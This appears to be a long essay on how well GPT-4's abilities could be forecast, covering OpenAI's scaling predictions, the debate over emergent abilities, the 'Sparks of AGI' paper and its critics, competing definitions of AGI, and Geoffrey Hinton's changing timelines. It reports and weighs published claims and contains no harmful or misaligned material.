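GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by a wide margin on almost every benchmark. Its lead over the specialised systems was often small (1.2 points in programming and 2.4 in working out what pronouns refer to), and one of them beat it on DROP. GPT-4 had an advantage on GSM-8K because OpenAI had included part of that benchmark's training set in the model's training data. What was new was that one general model achieved nearly all of these scores, with at most a few examples in the prompt.

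The exam results attracted more attention. On the bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the 90th percentile of human candidates and GPT-3.5 around the 10th. On the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, GPT-4 scored around the 88th percentile and GPT-3.5 around the 40th. In Advanced Placement calculus, a course for strong high-school students, GPT-4 earned a 4 out of 5 and GPT-3.5 a 1.

Percentiles can make progress look more sudden than it was. A moderate gain on the bar exam, from 213 to 298 points out of 400, was a rise from the 10th to the 90th percentile because many candidates score between those two figures.

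Elsewhere GPT-4 had hardly improved on GPT-3.5. Both models earned a 2 out of 5 in English literature and a 4 out of 6 in the writing section of the Graduate Record Examination. On the AMC 10, a mathematics competition for high-school students, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 and GPT-3.5 scored 36. GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy programming problems from the website LeetCode but only 3 of 45 hard ones. OpenAI also showed people both models' answers to 5,214 user requests, without telling them which model had written which. They preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2 percent of the time.

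### What OpenAI could predict

OpenAI had a practical reason to make forecasts of its own. A training run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the company wanted to learn from small runs how the large one would turn out. Its accurate prediction of the final loss, which it made shortly after training began, came from a formula of the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is computing power and c is the part of the loss that more computing power cannot remove. It fitted a, b and c to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The text was OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data.

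OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems in HumanEval. It extrapolated from smaller models, the largest of which used a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The pass rate for a problem is the share of attempts that produce a working program. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over a group of problems and changed the sign. It found that the result falls roughly as a power law, α × C^−k, where C is the computing power used to train the model and α and k are positive constants.

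Suppose, for example, that for one problem this quantity halves with every tenfold increase in computing power. If the first model has a pass rate of 1 percent, the next four will have pass rates of 10, 32, 56 and 75 percent. The improvement follows a regular curve, but to someone who tested only the first and third models, the ability would seem to appear almost from nothing.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, divided the others into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. The predictions were accurate for the group that OpenAI showed in detail and almost as good for most of the rest, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method works only for problems that small models solve at least occasionally, since there is otherwise no pass rate to extrapolate.

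Some abilities did not follow a regular curve. The Inverse Scaling Prize had collected tasks on which larger models did worse. One of these, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off. Earlier models became less accurate on this task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI cited this as an example of an ability that is hard to predict. It published no advance predictions for the bar exam or the other tests designed for humans, and said it hoped to register forecasts for more abilities before training future models.

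### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. McAleese gave GPT-3's skill at arithmetic as an example and thought GPT-4 might have other emergent abilities. If many abilities are emergent, people can't predict most of what they care about from a forecast of the model's loss.

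In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disputed this, arguing that many of the apparent jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A model's score can seem to jump even though its skill improves steadily if, for example, a sum has a ten-token answer that counts as correct only when every token is right. A model that gets each token right 70 percent of the time will get the whole answer right about 3 percent of the time (0.7^10). At 90 percent per token it succeeds 35 percent of the time, and at 97 percent it succeeds 74 percent of the time.

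When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, scores rose smoothly with model size. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the right option highest.

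Jason Wei, who had led the 2022 paper that popularized the term "emergent abilities", replied that for many tasks, such as arithmetic, people want an exact answer. Later experiments also found jumps that remained when the scoring changed. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, reported that on some benchmarks models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a certain value, even when the score gives partial credit.

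The two sides are partly answering different questions. Schaeffer and his colleagues showed that a sudden rise in a score doesn't necessarily mean a sudden change in the model. But to predict the rise, a forecaster has to know the right measure beforehand and have small models to apply it to. OpenAI had both for programming. People outside the company had no smaller versions of GPT-4 to test, so even an ability that grew smoothly could surprise them.

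### Who was surprised, and by what

The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT one of his midterm exams, and it earned a D. In January 2023 he bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, that no AI would earn As on five out of six of his exams by early 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm in March, and Caplan later lost the bet. Barnett was less likely to be surprised, because in December 2022 he had estimated that GPT-4 would improve on GPT-3 by about as much as GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2.

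Barnett's estimate comes from a comment by a reader called hold_my_fish under Robert_AIZI's post. The reader thought the gain was about that size or somewhat smaller. GPT-3 had followed GPT-2 by one year while GPT-4 took three more, so the reader judged that progress had been only about a third as fast. After the yearly releases of 2019 and 2020, hold_my_fish had expected GPT-4 in 2021. Branwen found GPT-4 much like the follow-up one might have predicted in May 2020, but not what one might have predicted in February 2022, when he thought its training had begun. By then he had seen so many impressive results from other laboratories that he expected more.

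Before GPT-4's release, the blogger nostalgebraist wrote in *gpt-4 prediction* that nobody could make detailed numerical forecasts of its abilities that were more than trivially informed. Steinhardt's hour of work on MMLU suggests that this was too pessimistic about benchmark scores. But nostalgebraist also predicted that GPT-4 would not be very useful, and none of the benchmark forecasts addressed that.

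Steinhardt attributes most of the surprise to people looking at the best current system and adding whatever improvement feels reasonable. Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT 2030 look like*, calls this a zeroth-order forecast. He recommends a first-order forecast, which measures how fast performance has been rising, extends the trend, and considers reasons it might slow down or speed up. Caplan's bet looks like a zeroth-order forecast, since a D suggests a weak student with years of work ahead. A first-order forecast would have done well on MMLU. Adding 1.2 points a month to Chinchilla's March 2022 score gives 85.5 percent by June 2023, and GPT-4 scored 86.4.

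The explanation does not work as well for the 2021 MATH forecasts, because there was hardly any trend to extend then, and the little there was pointed to slow progress. Forecasters can also know the rate of progress and still be too cautious. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, a mid-January 2026 forecast of the length of software tasks AI could complete by the end of the year already seemed too conservative by early March.

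People who extrapolated from published results had little reason to be surprised by GPT-4's knowledge of academic subjects. But Cotra wrote that many researchers told her they were surprised specifically by its programming and reasoning, even after using the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's programming ability more precisely than any other practical skill, so the researchers' surprise came at least partly from not having OpenAI's data.

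Researchers were surprised by GPT-4's reasoning, but there is no comparable forecast to measure that surprise against, and the published scores are mixed. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 on grade-school mathematics, with some help from its training data, and slightly worse on the AMC 10. Researchers who were impressed by its reasoning were probably relying less on these scores than on problems they had given it themselves.

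## The paper that claimed "sparks" of general intelligence

The best-known collection of such problems appeared about a week after GPT-4's release. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (March 2023), fourteen researchers at Microsoft Research described months of experiments with an early version of GPT-4. They concluded that one could reasonably regard it as "an early (yet still incomplete) version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) system". The lead author was Sébastien Bubeck, a machine-learning theorist and former Princeton professor, and his co-authors included Peter Lee, head of Microsoft's research division. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, according to a May 2023 New York Times article republished in Khaleej Times as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*.

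The team tested a version of GPT-4 that accepted only text and that OpenAI had not yet trained to avoid hate speech and misinformation. Microsoft said this version was more powerful than the one the public received.

### Why the team avoided benchmarks

Bubeck gave his reasons that month in an episode of Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so he could not be sure that a benchmark question was new to the model. The makers of BIG-bench had put an identifying code in their files so that people could check whether a model had been trained on them, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck concluded that it had been trained on the whole benchmark. The evidence does not establish that, since the model could have learned the code from a few files, but it is reason enough to distrust GPT-4's scores on BIG-bench.

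He also thought that existing benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4, and that exams for humans don't test abilities that every human candidate has. On a set of practice interview questions for programmers at Amazon, GPT-4 scored higher than every human user of the practice website. But the interview doesn't test whether candidates can remember what happened the day before, because employers assume they can, and GPT-4 would have failed such a test.

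The team therefore made up unusual problems, asked follow-up questions and varied the details. In their introduction, they acknowledged that this approach was subjective and informal and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation.

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" takes its definition of intelligence from a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote in 1994 and 52 researchers signed. The statement describes intelligence as a very general mental ability that includes the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, understand complex ideas, learn quickly and learn from experience. The choice drew criticism because the statement also covers differences in average IQ between racial groups, a subject on which Gottfredson's views are highly controversial. In April 2023 the web developer Baldur Bjarnason (2023), in *Linda Gottfredson*, pointed out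 that she had written the definition and linked to a page about her by the Southern Poverty Law Center, an American organisation that monitors extremism.

This is a reason to object to the citation, but it is irrelevant to what GPT-4 could do. The definition's content matters more, because it includes planning and learning from experience, and the team found GPT-4 weak at both.

### What the demonstrations were meant to rule out

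Bubeck said he was won over one night when he thought of his three-year-old daughter, who loved unicorns, and asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ. TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical documents, describes a picture as a list of shapes with coordinates, so a model that has only processed text has to work out where the legs go in relation to the body. The drawing was imperfect, but it had the parts that make a unicorn recognisable. Bubeck wanted to rule out copying, and he was fairly sure that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online. The team then deleted the code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to turn the picture back into a unicorn. It restored the horn, which would have been difficult for a model that could only reproduce a complete program from memory.

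Bubeck took GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn as a sign that it understood what a unicorn is. A more modest explanation is that it combined TikZ code for other objects with written descriptions of unicorns. Even then, the drawing was probably not in its training data.

In one of its first requests, the team asked GPT-4 for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The standard proof multiplies together the primes in any finite list and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the result's prime factors are not on the list. GPT-4 had surely seen this proof many times in training. The rhyme made the proof harder to recite, because the model had to keep each step valid while choosing words for their sound. Its success shows it could meet two unrelated demands at once, but not that it could find a proof by itself.

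To test whether GPT-4 could use tools, the team told it that it could use a search engine, and it searched when it lacked information. Text about search engines is common, so Bubeck also tested it with tools he had invented. He explained in ordinary English what each command did, then gave GPT-4 a problem to solve with the commands, and it used them correctly. The model could not have memorised these commands in training, although it had seen many programs of the same general kind.

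The team also tested theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, even when they are wrong. Psychologists test this in children with a story in which a girl puts away an object and someone moves it while she is out of the room. The story is famous, so the team wrote a modern version in which Alice saves a photo in one folder of a shared online drive and Bob moves it to another without telling her. GPT-4 correctly answered that Alice would look in the first folder. The new setting makes it less likely that the model was repeating the original story, but the structure is the same, so a model that had learned it could also have answered correctly.

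In the podcast, Bubeck went much further and said he could not distinguish GPT-4's theory of mind from an adult's. His example was the thoughtful advice it gave him after an argument with his wife. The internet has plenty of advice on such arguments, so this example is weaker evidence than the folder test.

### What GPT-4 could not do

Bubeck's favourite example of GPT-4's failures was a puzzle in which the model has to change one number in a sum to reach a different total. To make 3 × 7 + 5 × 4 equal 50 instead of 41, a person can try each number in turn and find that the 7 has to become a 10. GPT-4 instead gave an answer immediately without checking it. When the answer was wrong, the model went on to justify it, because a language model continues the text in front of it, and that text now included the mistake.

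GPT-4 could solve problems from mathematics olympiads but sometimes made mistakes adding two numbers. It did better when it wrote out each step, but it often skipped steps. It also invented facts. When the team asked where the McDonald's at Seattle's airport was, it gave gate C2 instead of B3. A second copy of GPT-4 could catch invented details in a summary by comparing the summary with the original text, but Bubeck knew of no reliable way to catch mistakes like the one about the airport.

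GPT-4 also had no memory of earlier sessions, so a user who taught it an invented tool had to explain the tool again the next day. And it had not proved any theorem that mathematicians did not already know how to prove. Bubeck thought that proving one would be the clearest demonstration of intelligence.

### Early generality and the belief that scaling suffices

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" claimed that GPT-4 already showed some general intelligence, not that larger versions would reach AGI. It said that deeper and more complete forms of AGI might need a new paradigm beyond next-word prediction. In the podcast, Bubeck described more specific changes, all to method rather than size. He thought predicting words might be a good enough way for a model to acquire intelligence during training, but that a system would need something else when producing text, so that it could plan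 ahead and go back to correct mistakes. He also saw a fundamental limit in learning only from existing text, and suggested giving systems a simulator in which to run experiments.

Bubeck agreed with his interviewer's description of GPT-4 as "lowercase" AGI. He thought a model with memory and the ability to learn would qualify as uppercase AGI. His view is closer to that of Anna, the imaginary researcher who thought language models lacked a lasting memory, than to Ben's belief that scaling suffices. Unlike Anna, Bubeck gave no date for AGI, and he said it was unclear whether progress would keep accelerating.

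He did credit scale with GPT-4's progress so far. His hypothesis was that the training data were so varied that a model could make sense of them all only by becoming intelligent. As an illustration, he compared a small network that learns only from systems of equations with three unknowns to one that learns from the same equations and all of Wikipedia. Only the second can solve systems with four or five unknowns. Bubeck's explanation closely resembled the one Branwen had proposed in 2020. But even if it is correct, it does not imply that more data and parameters would give a model lasting memory or the ability to plan.

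Bubeck was also openly surprised, saying that perhaps nobody outside OpenAI had expected intelligence to come from next-word prediction. As a doctoral student, he had thought that programs might beat people at Go by the end of the 2010s and master language about 20 years later. He said GPT-3 had already "basically solved language", much earlier than he had expected.

### Criticism of the evidence

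The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, replied almost immediately in an essay that Communications of the ACM republished. He called the paper a press release posing as science, and said its central claim was so open to interpretation that a calculator might also count as an early and incomplete AGI. The comparison is unfair, because "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" based its claim on the range of tasks GPT-4 could do. But the paper set no threshold for how wide that range had to be, so it is hard to say what result would have disproved the claim.

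Marcus's more serious objection was that, without access to the training data, other scientists could not test whether GPT-4 was reasoning or repeating its training data. His colleague Ernest Davis added that OpenAI had begun to train on people's experiments with its models, so even a newly invented question might soon be in the data. Bubeck also worried about repetition, so he invented his own problems. An invented problem makes exact copying unlikely, but nobody can judge how different it is from the training data without seeing the data.

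Outsiders could not repeat the experiments because they had no access to the early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had tested. If the public model failed at one of the tasks, Microsoft could answer that its own version had been better. A success would support the paper only on that task.

The paper also presented examples without systematically counting failures. Ece Kamar, a co-author, told the New York Times that the model's impressive behaviour was not always consistent. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in five, and researchers try ten versions of it. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. A reader who sees only the success learns little about how reliable the model is, because a much better model would have produced one too. A single success can still refute the claim that a language model could never solve such a problem, and many people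 had believed such claims. Later researchers ran controlled tests to find out how far GPT-4's abilities extended beyond familiar problems.

Maarten Sap, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that large companies were using the research paper format for publicity. He noted that the authors had called their own approach subjective and informal. Bubeck and Lee said they chose the phrase "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture the imagination of other researchers, which partly supports Sap's complaint. Still, the paper includes a long list of GPT-4's failures, which is unusual for an advertisement, and Microsoft's financial interest in OpenAI does not make GPT-4's reported successes false.

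Talia Ringer, a computer scientist quoted in University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), found some of the phenomena interesting but thought the claims were exaggerated and worried that they would lead people to trust a flawed system. In *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, including Ringer, argued against making AGI the field's main goal. They argued that talk of AGI makes bad science worse and creates an illusion of consensus.

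Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that GPT-4's answers came from anything like human reasoning or common sense. She said everyone tends to see human qualities in complicated machines, including people who work in the field. Her point applies well to Bubeck's story about his marriage, but less well to the horn or the invented tools, where anyone could check whether the program worked.

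### Whether current models already count as AGI

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (October 2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, its former director of research, argued that the best language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. This went further than the "Sparks" paper, which had said GPT-4 could be viewed as an "early" version of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but is now famous as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They thought later generations would likewise regard GPT-4 and its rivals as the first real examples of AGI, despite their invented citations and arithmetic mistakes.

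They considered the models general because of the range of topics, tasks, languages and kinds of data the models could handle. They gave particular weight to learning from the prompt, including few-shot learning, because it lets a model do things its designers never planned. They conceded that passing a bar exam does not make a model a qualified lawyer, since the exam doesn't test many other skills that a human who passes is assumed to have.

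Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, compared the paper's claim to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in one summer. The following month, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) gave a more detailed answer in *Levels of AGI*. They agreed that generality was essential but argued that a general system also has to perform well. A model that can write programs and do mathematics but is often wrong has breadth without enough depth.

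Morris and colleagues graded systems by how well they do most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. "Emerging AGI" is at least equal to an unskilled person, and "Competent AGI" is at least as good as the median adult who has the relevant skill. Higher levels require matching the top 10 percent, matching the top 1 percent, and outperforming everyone. They put ChatGPT and similar models at the Emerging level and judged that no system had reached Competent, the level they thought best matched most earlier definitions of AGI. They rated the best language models as competent only at some narrow tasks, such as simple programming and writing short essays. These ratings were approximate because nobody had yet built a standard test for the levels.

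Two years later, a group that included both Marcus and Yoshua Bengio proposed a numerical score for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The group took ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, adapted tests of each for AI, and gave each a weight of 10 percent. A system would need to score 100 percent to count as AGI.

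| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

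GPT-4's zero for on-the-spot reasoning is hard to reconcile with Bubeck's account. The category covers deduction and planning as well as theory of mind, in which he had been unable to tell GPT-4 from an adult. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because he used an early version and Hendrycks and colleagues tested a wider set of abilities. But the zero suggests that the examples in the Sparks paper were a poor guide to GPT-4's performance on a systematic test. The zeros for storing long-term memories, however, fit what Bubeck said in 2023. He thought this was the gap between GPT-4 and full AGI, and GPT-5 had still not closed it.

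The totals depend heavily on the equal weights. Without the two sensory categories, GPT-4 has 27 of 80 points (34 percent) and GPT-5 has 47 (59 percent). A score of 57 percent also doesn't mean that developers have done 57 percent of the work, since the missing abilities may be harder to build. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the definition doesn't specify whether a system that performs well only when someone prompts it would be enough.

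### The claim in *Nature* and its critics

In February 2026 two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that AGI had arrived. In their essay, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) informally defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They argued that people should judge machines as they judge one another, by behaviour and without demanding perfection.

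Chen and his co-authors divided the evidence into three levels, according to Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In a test at the same university in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 percent of the time, more often than they judged the real people to be human. The second level includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. They thought the best models had reached both levels. They did not require the third, revolutionary scientific discovery, because it is beyond most humans. Much of this evidence comes from models newer than GPT-4, and it cannot show that GPT-4 was already AGI in March 2023.

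Several philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour cannot be enough to establish intelligence, because a huge table listing a good answer to every possible question would behave perfectly without being intelligent. Such a table would have to be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin replied by citing language models as proof that an unintelligent system can be much smaller. His reply assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

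Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. This is a fair criticism of their argument, but it doesn't settle whether AGI requires a body, since most definitions leave out physical tasks. Another commenter, Will Conner, thought they had dealt too quickly with the view that general intelligence requires forming and pursuing one's own goals. Chen and colleagues had compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. The comparison clarifies their view but gives little reason to accept that an oracle would have general intelligence.

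In a letter in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) challenged the comparison between minds and models. Vannacci argued that engineers know a language model works by predicting tokens, which explains its behaviour without any appeal to intelligence, and that human behaviour has no such alternative explanation. However, knowing that a network learned to predict tokens does not reveal how it predicts them. As in Branwen's example of sums, it might have memorised answers or learned to add. Vannacci's argument also seems to imply that people would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain.

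Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus made a more practical objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026). They cited an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Models and people often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgement while the models still gave confident ratings. This difference matters to anyone who relies on the models' answers, however they define intelligence. The three also argued that AGI originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues had weakened the term to fit current models.

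Meanwhile, models had begun to pass the test that Bubeck proposed in 2023. In August 2025, Bubeck, who had moved to OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 Pro had improved a result in a recent mathematics paper and that he had checked the proof. The researchers who wrote that paper had already posted a stronger result. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors accepted that language models had since produced correct proofs for some open problems, but did not see this as a sign of general intelligence. They argued that the models seemed to have searched through and recombined known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open mainly because few people had worked on them.

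## Researchers who publicly changed their estimates

The most widely publicised predictions about AI in the spring of 2023 came from senior researchers who said they had badly misjudged how long human-level AI would take. The best known of these researchers was Geoffrey Hinton. In 1986 he had co-written the paper that popularised backpropagation, the procedure that developers use to train almost every modern neural network. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and he had worked for Google since 2013.

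### When Hinton changed his mind

According to the New Statesman (June 2023), Hinton suggested in 2015 that AI would not match the brain until at least 2070. He made a new estimate public in a CBS (2023) interview broadcast on 25 March 2023, eleven days after GPT-4's release. The key passage also appears in the University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI*. Hinton said that until quite recently he had expected "general purpose AI" in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. Asked whether five years was a silly guess, he would not completely rule it out.

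CBS recorded its interview with Hinton on 1 March, two weeks before GPT-4's release, according to a description of the video that the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted. The New Statesman also quotes remarks that Hinton made in Toronto on 1 March. Viewers of the broadcast, however, could easily have concluded that GPT-4 had changed his mind.

Other accounts put the change even earlier. TIME's *Geoffrey Hinton* describes a "slow eureka moment" during February 2023. That month Hinton emailed Roger Grosse, a colleague at the University of Toronto. Grosse told the New Statesman that Hinton was worried about the rate of progress and thought there was a good chance of humanity ending in the next 20 years. A New York Times interview, excerpted in *A brief collection of Hinton's recent comments on AGI risk*, reported that his view had changed "last year", meaning 2022. When Lazarus (2023), in *The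 godfather of AI*, asked what had changed, Hinton named PaLM, which Google had published in April 2022. He had been shocked that it could explain why a joke was funny.

The accounts are not fully consistent. In September 2023 Hinton told Toronto Life that he had still believed in the brain's superiority "last year", which contradicts the New York Times. Perhaps PaLM impressed him in 2022 and he drew the larger conclusion only in February. Either way, his timeline rules out Noema's link between his "epiphany" and the release of GPT-4. Bing's chatbot already ran on GPT-4 in February, so he could have used the model without knowing it, but in these interviews he named PaLM, ChatGPT and GPT-4, not Bing.

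At a conference in early May, Hinton gave GPT-4's performance as one reason for his new view. He described telling it that some rooms in his house were white, some blue and some yellow, and that yellow paint fades to white within a year, then asking what he should do if he wanted them all white in two years. GPT-4 told him to paint the blue rooms yellow. Hinton had not expected it to solve the puzzle, because the answer depends on understanding what "fades" means and on keeping track of time. This is only one example, and he had already revised his estimate two months earlier.

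On 3 May Hinton wrote on Twitter that he now predicted "5 to 20 years but without much confidence". This was close to the estimate he had given CBS before GPT-4 came out, which was 20 years or less, with five not ruled out. His tone changed more. In March he had said only that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. He resigned from Google on 31 March, and in May he gave a series of alarmed interviews. The February email suggests that he had been just as alarmed in private, and he told Lazarus that anyone who works for an organisation inevitably censors themselves. The public therefore heard his alarm after GPT-4's release, although he had formed the belief before it.

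### The argument from digital learning

Hinton had spent his career trying to make neural networks more like the brain because he assumed this would improve them. In Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, he said his change of mind began with an attempt to reduce AI's energy use. The brain runs on about 12 watts, while a large language model needs halls full of computers. He tried a way of learning closer to the brain's, but the resulting networks were less capable and could pass on what they had learned only slowly, as a teacher instructs a student. He began to suspect that he had been wrong to assume that more brain-like systems were better.

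His argument starts from copying. A trained digital network is a list of numbers, and any suitable computer can run an exact copy of it. Suppose that 10,000 copies begin with the same connection strengths, w, and that each reads a different part of the data. Copy number i works out the change, Δᵢ, that would improve its own predictions. The copies then exchange their changes, and every copy applies the average:

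w_new = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀,₀₀₀) / 10,000

Afterwards the copies are identical again, and each has learned from 10,000 times as much data as it read. Two people cannot do this because their brains are wired differently, so a change that stores a fact in one brain would not store it in the other. They have to use language instead. Bengio, who later took up the argument, put the speed of speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, reading aloud a 16-bit change for each connection in a network with a trillion connections would take about 13,000 years. Much of that information would be redundant, but the difference in speed is still enormous.

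Hinton illustrated the benefit of learning from more data by comparing a doctor who has seen a thousand patients with one who has seen 100 million. The second doctor will have seen many cases of a rare disease that the first may have seen only once, and may notice patterns that nobody could find in a small sample.

He also argued that backpropagation may be a better learning procedure than the brain's. He estimated that the large language models of the time had about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, and guessed that GPT-4 held perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as one person. By those figures, GPT-4 would hold 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection as the brain.

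He gave other figures that spring. *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reports "hundreds of times" as much knowledge, and the New Statesman reports his view that at least ten trillion of the brain's connections store knowledge. If a model has 200 times the knowledge of a person but only a tenth as many connections, its advantage per connection falls to 2,000 times. That would still be large, but the range shows how rough the estimate is.

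Hinton told TIME that existing digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and was "just not scaled up quite as big", which comes close to the belief that scaling is enough. If he is right, machines do not have to become more like brains to overtake them. TIME added that, at the rate models were growing, they could have 100 trillion connections in less than five years.

This argument is about a kind of system and hardly depends on GPT-4's exam results. It would apply equally to PaLM, and the point about copying holds for any model because it follows from how digital computers work. Hinton told the New Statesman that AI's progress "shouldn't have been so much of a surprise", so his revision looks partly like the correction of an old mistake. Carlsmith thought such a correction could be reasonable even without much new evidence.

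### Weaknesses in the argument

The comparison of knowledge per connection is the easiest part to dispute. OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's size, and nobody has a good way to measure how much a person knows. Brain connections and model parameters are also different kinds of things, and many of the brain's connections serve sight, movement and other functions that a text model lacks.

A model's greater knowledge also comes partly from the amount of text it is trained on. GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of training text contain roughly 95 billion words, assuming six bytes per word. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 2,000 years to read them. People learn to speak and reason from far less, so backpropagation may be better than human learning at storing knowledge but worse at learning from few examples. Hinton replied, according to Hamilton, that a system like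 GPT-4 learns new things quickly once trained, much as an experienced physicist absorbs a new finding faster than a student does. But GPT-4 did not retain what it learned from a prompt in the next session.

Hinton's argument about copies sharing knowledge applies to how developers train a model. The copies of GPT-4 that answered users' questions in 2023 did not update one another as they worked, and GPT-4 still made simple reasoning errors despite the shared learning in its training. The advantage would be much greater if models could keep learning from their work and pool the results, but Hinton's argument does not show how soon developers will achieve that.

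Hinton's own experiments are weak evidence about the brain, because they show only that one attempt at brain-like learning did worse than backpropagation, and another might do better.

Hinton's argument also doesn't imply a date. He said that people were still better at reasoning, and put GPT-4's reasoning at an IQ of about 80 or 90. If knowledge per connection determined reasoning ability, a model that knew a thousand times as much as a person should already have been ahead. Matching the brain's 100 trillion connections is an odd milestone if each artificial connection holds thousands of times as much knowledge. Something else must determine how fast reasoning improves, and Hinton judged that speed from the recent pace of progress and from intuition.

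Michael Luck, who directed an AI institute at King's College London, told the New Statesman that human-level AI was hard even to define and that he did not know how close it was. In October 2023, after Hinton appeared on the American programme 60 Minutes, Marcus complained in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* that the programme had made almost no effort to press Hinton on his factual claims. The same criticism applies to much of the coverage, since many articles repeated the figures for connections and knowledge without indicating that they were guesses.

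### Hinton's later estimates

Hinton was more open about his uncertainty than the headlines suggested. The Algorithmic Bridge argued that readers noticed how frightened he was and how many experts agreed, but not how confident he was. In a Guardian interview republished by Technology Times, he estimated that AGI was 5 to 20 years away but would not rule out one or two years, or a hundred. He also told NPR that AGI might be "only five years away", according to Musto.

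The ranges he gave in later years are easier to compare as calendar years.

| Date of statement | What he was predicting | His estimate | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | General-purpose AI | 20 years or less | By 2043 |
| May 2023 | AI smarter than people | 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| Early 2024 | AI smarter than people | 50 percent within 20 years | 50 percent by 2044 |
| April 2025 | Superintelligent AI | 4 to 19 years | 2029 to 2044 |
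| November 2026 | AI much smarter than people | 3 to 10 years | 2029 to 2036 |

Hinton gave the early 2024 estimate in a lecture at Oxford. An even chance by 2044 is, if anything, more cautious than his earlier range, which ended in 2043, though Analytics India Magazine attributed the change to faster progress. His April 2025 range was a year later in calendar years, but PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* called it a significant acceleration. Hinton did say on that occasion that there was "a good chance" of 10 years or less, and CBS (2025) quotes him as saying that AI had developed even faster than he thought.

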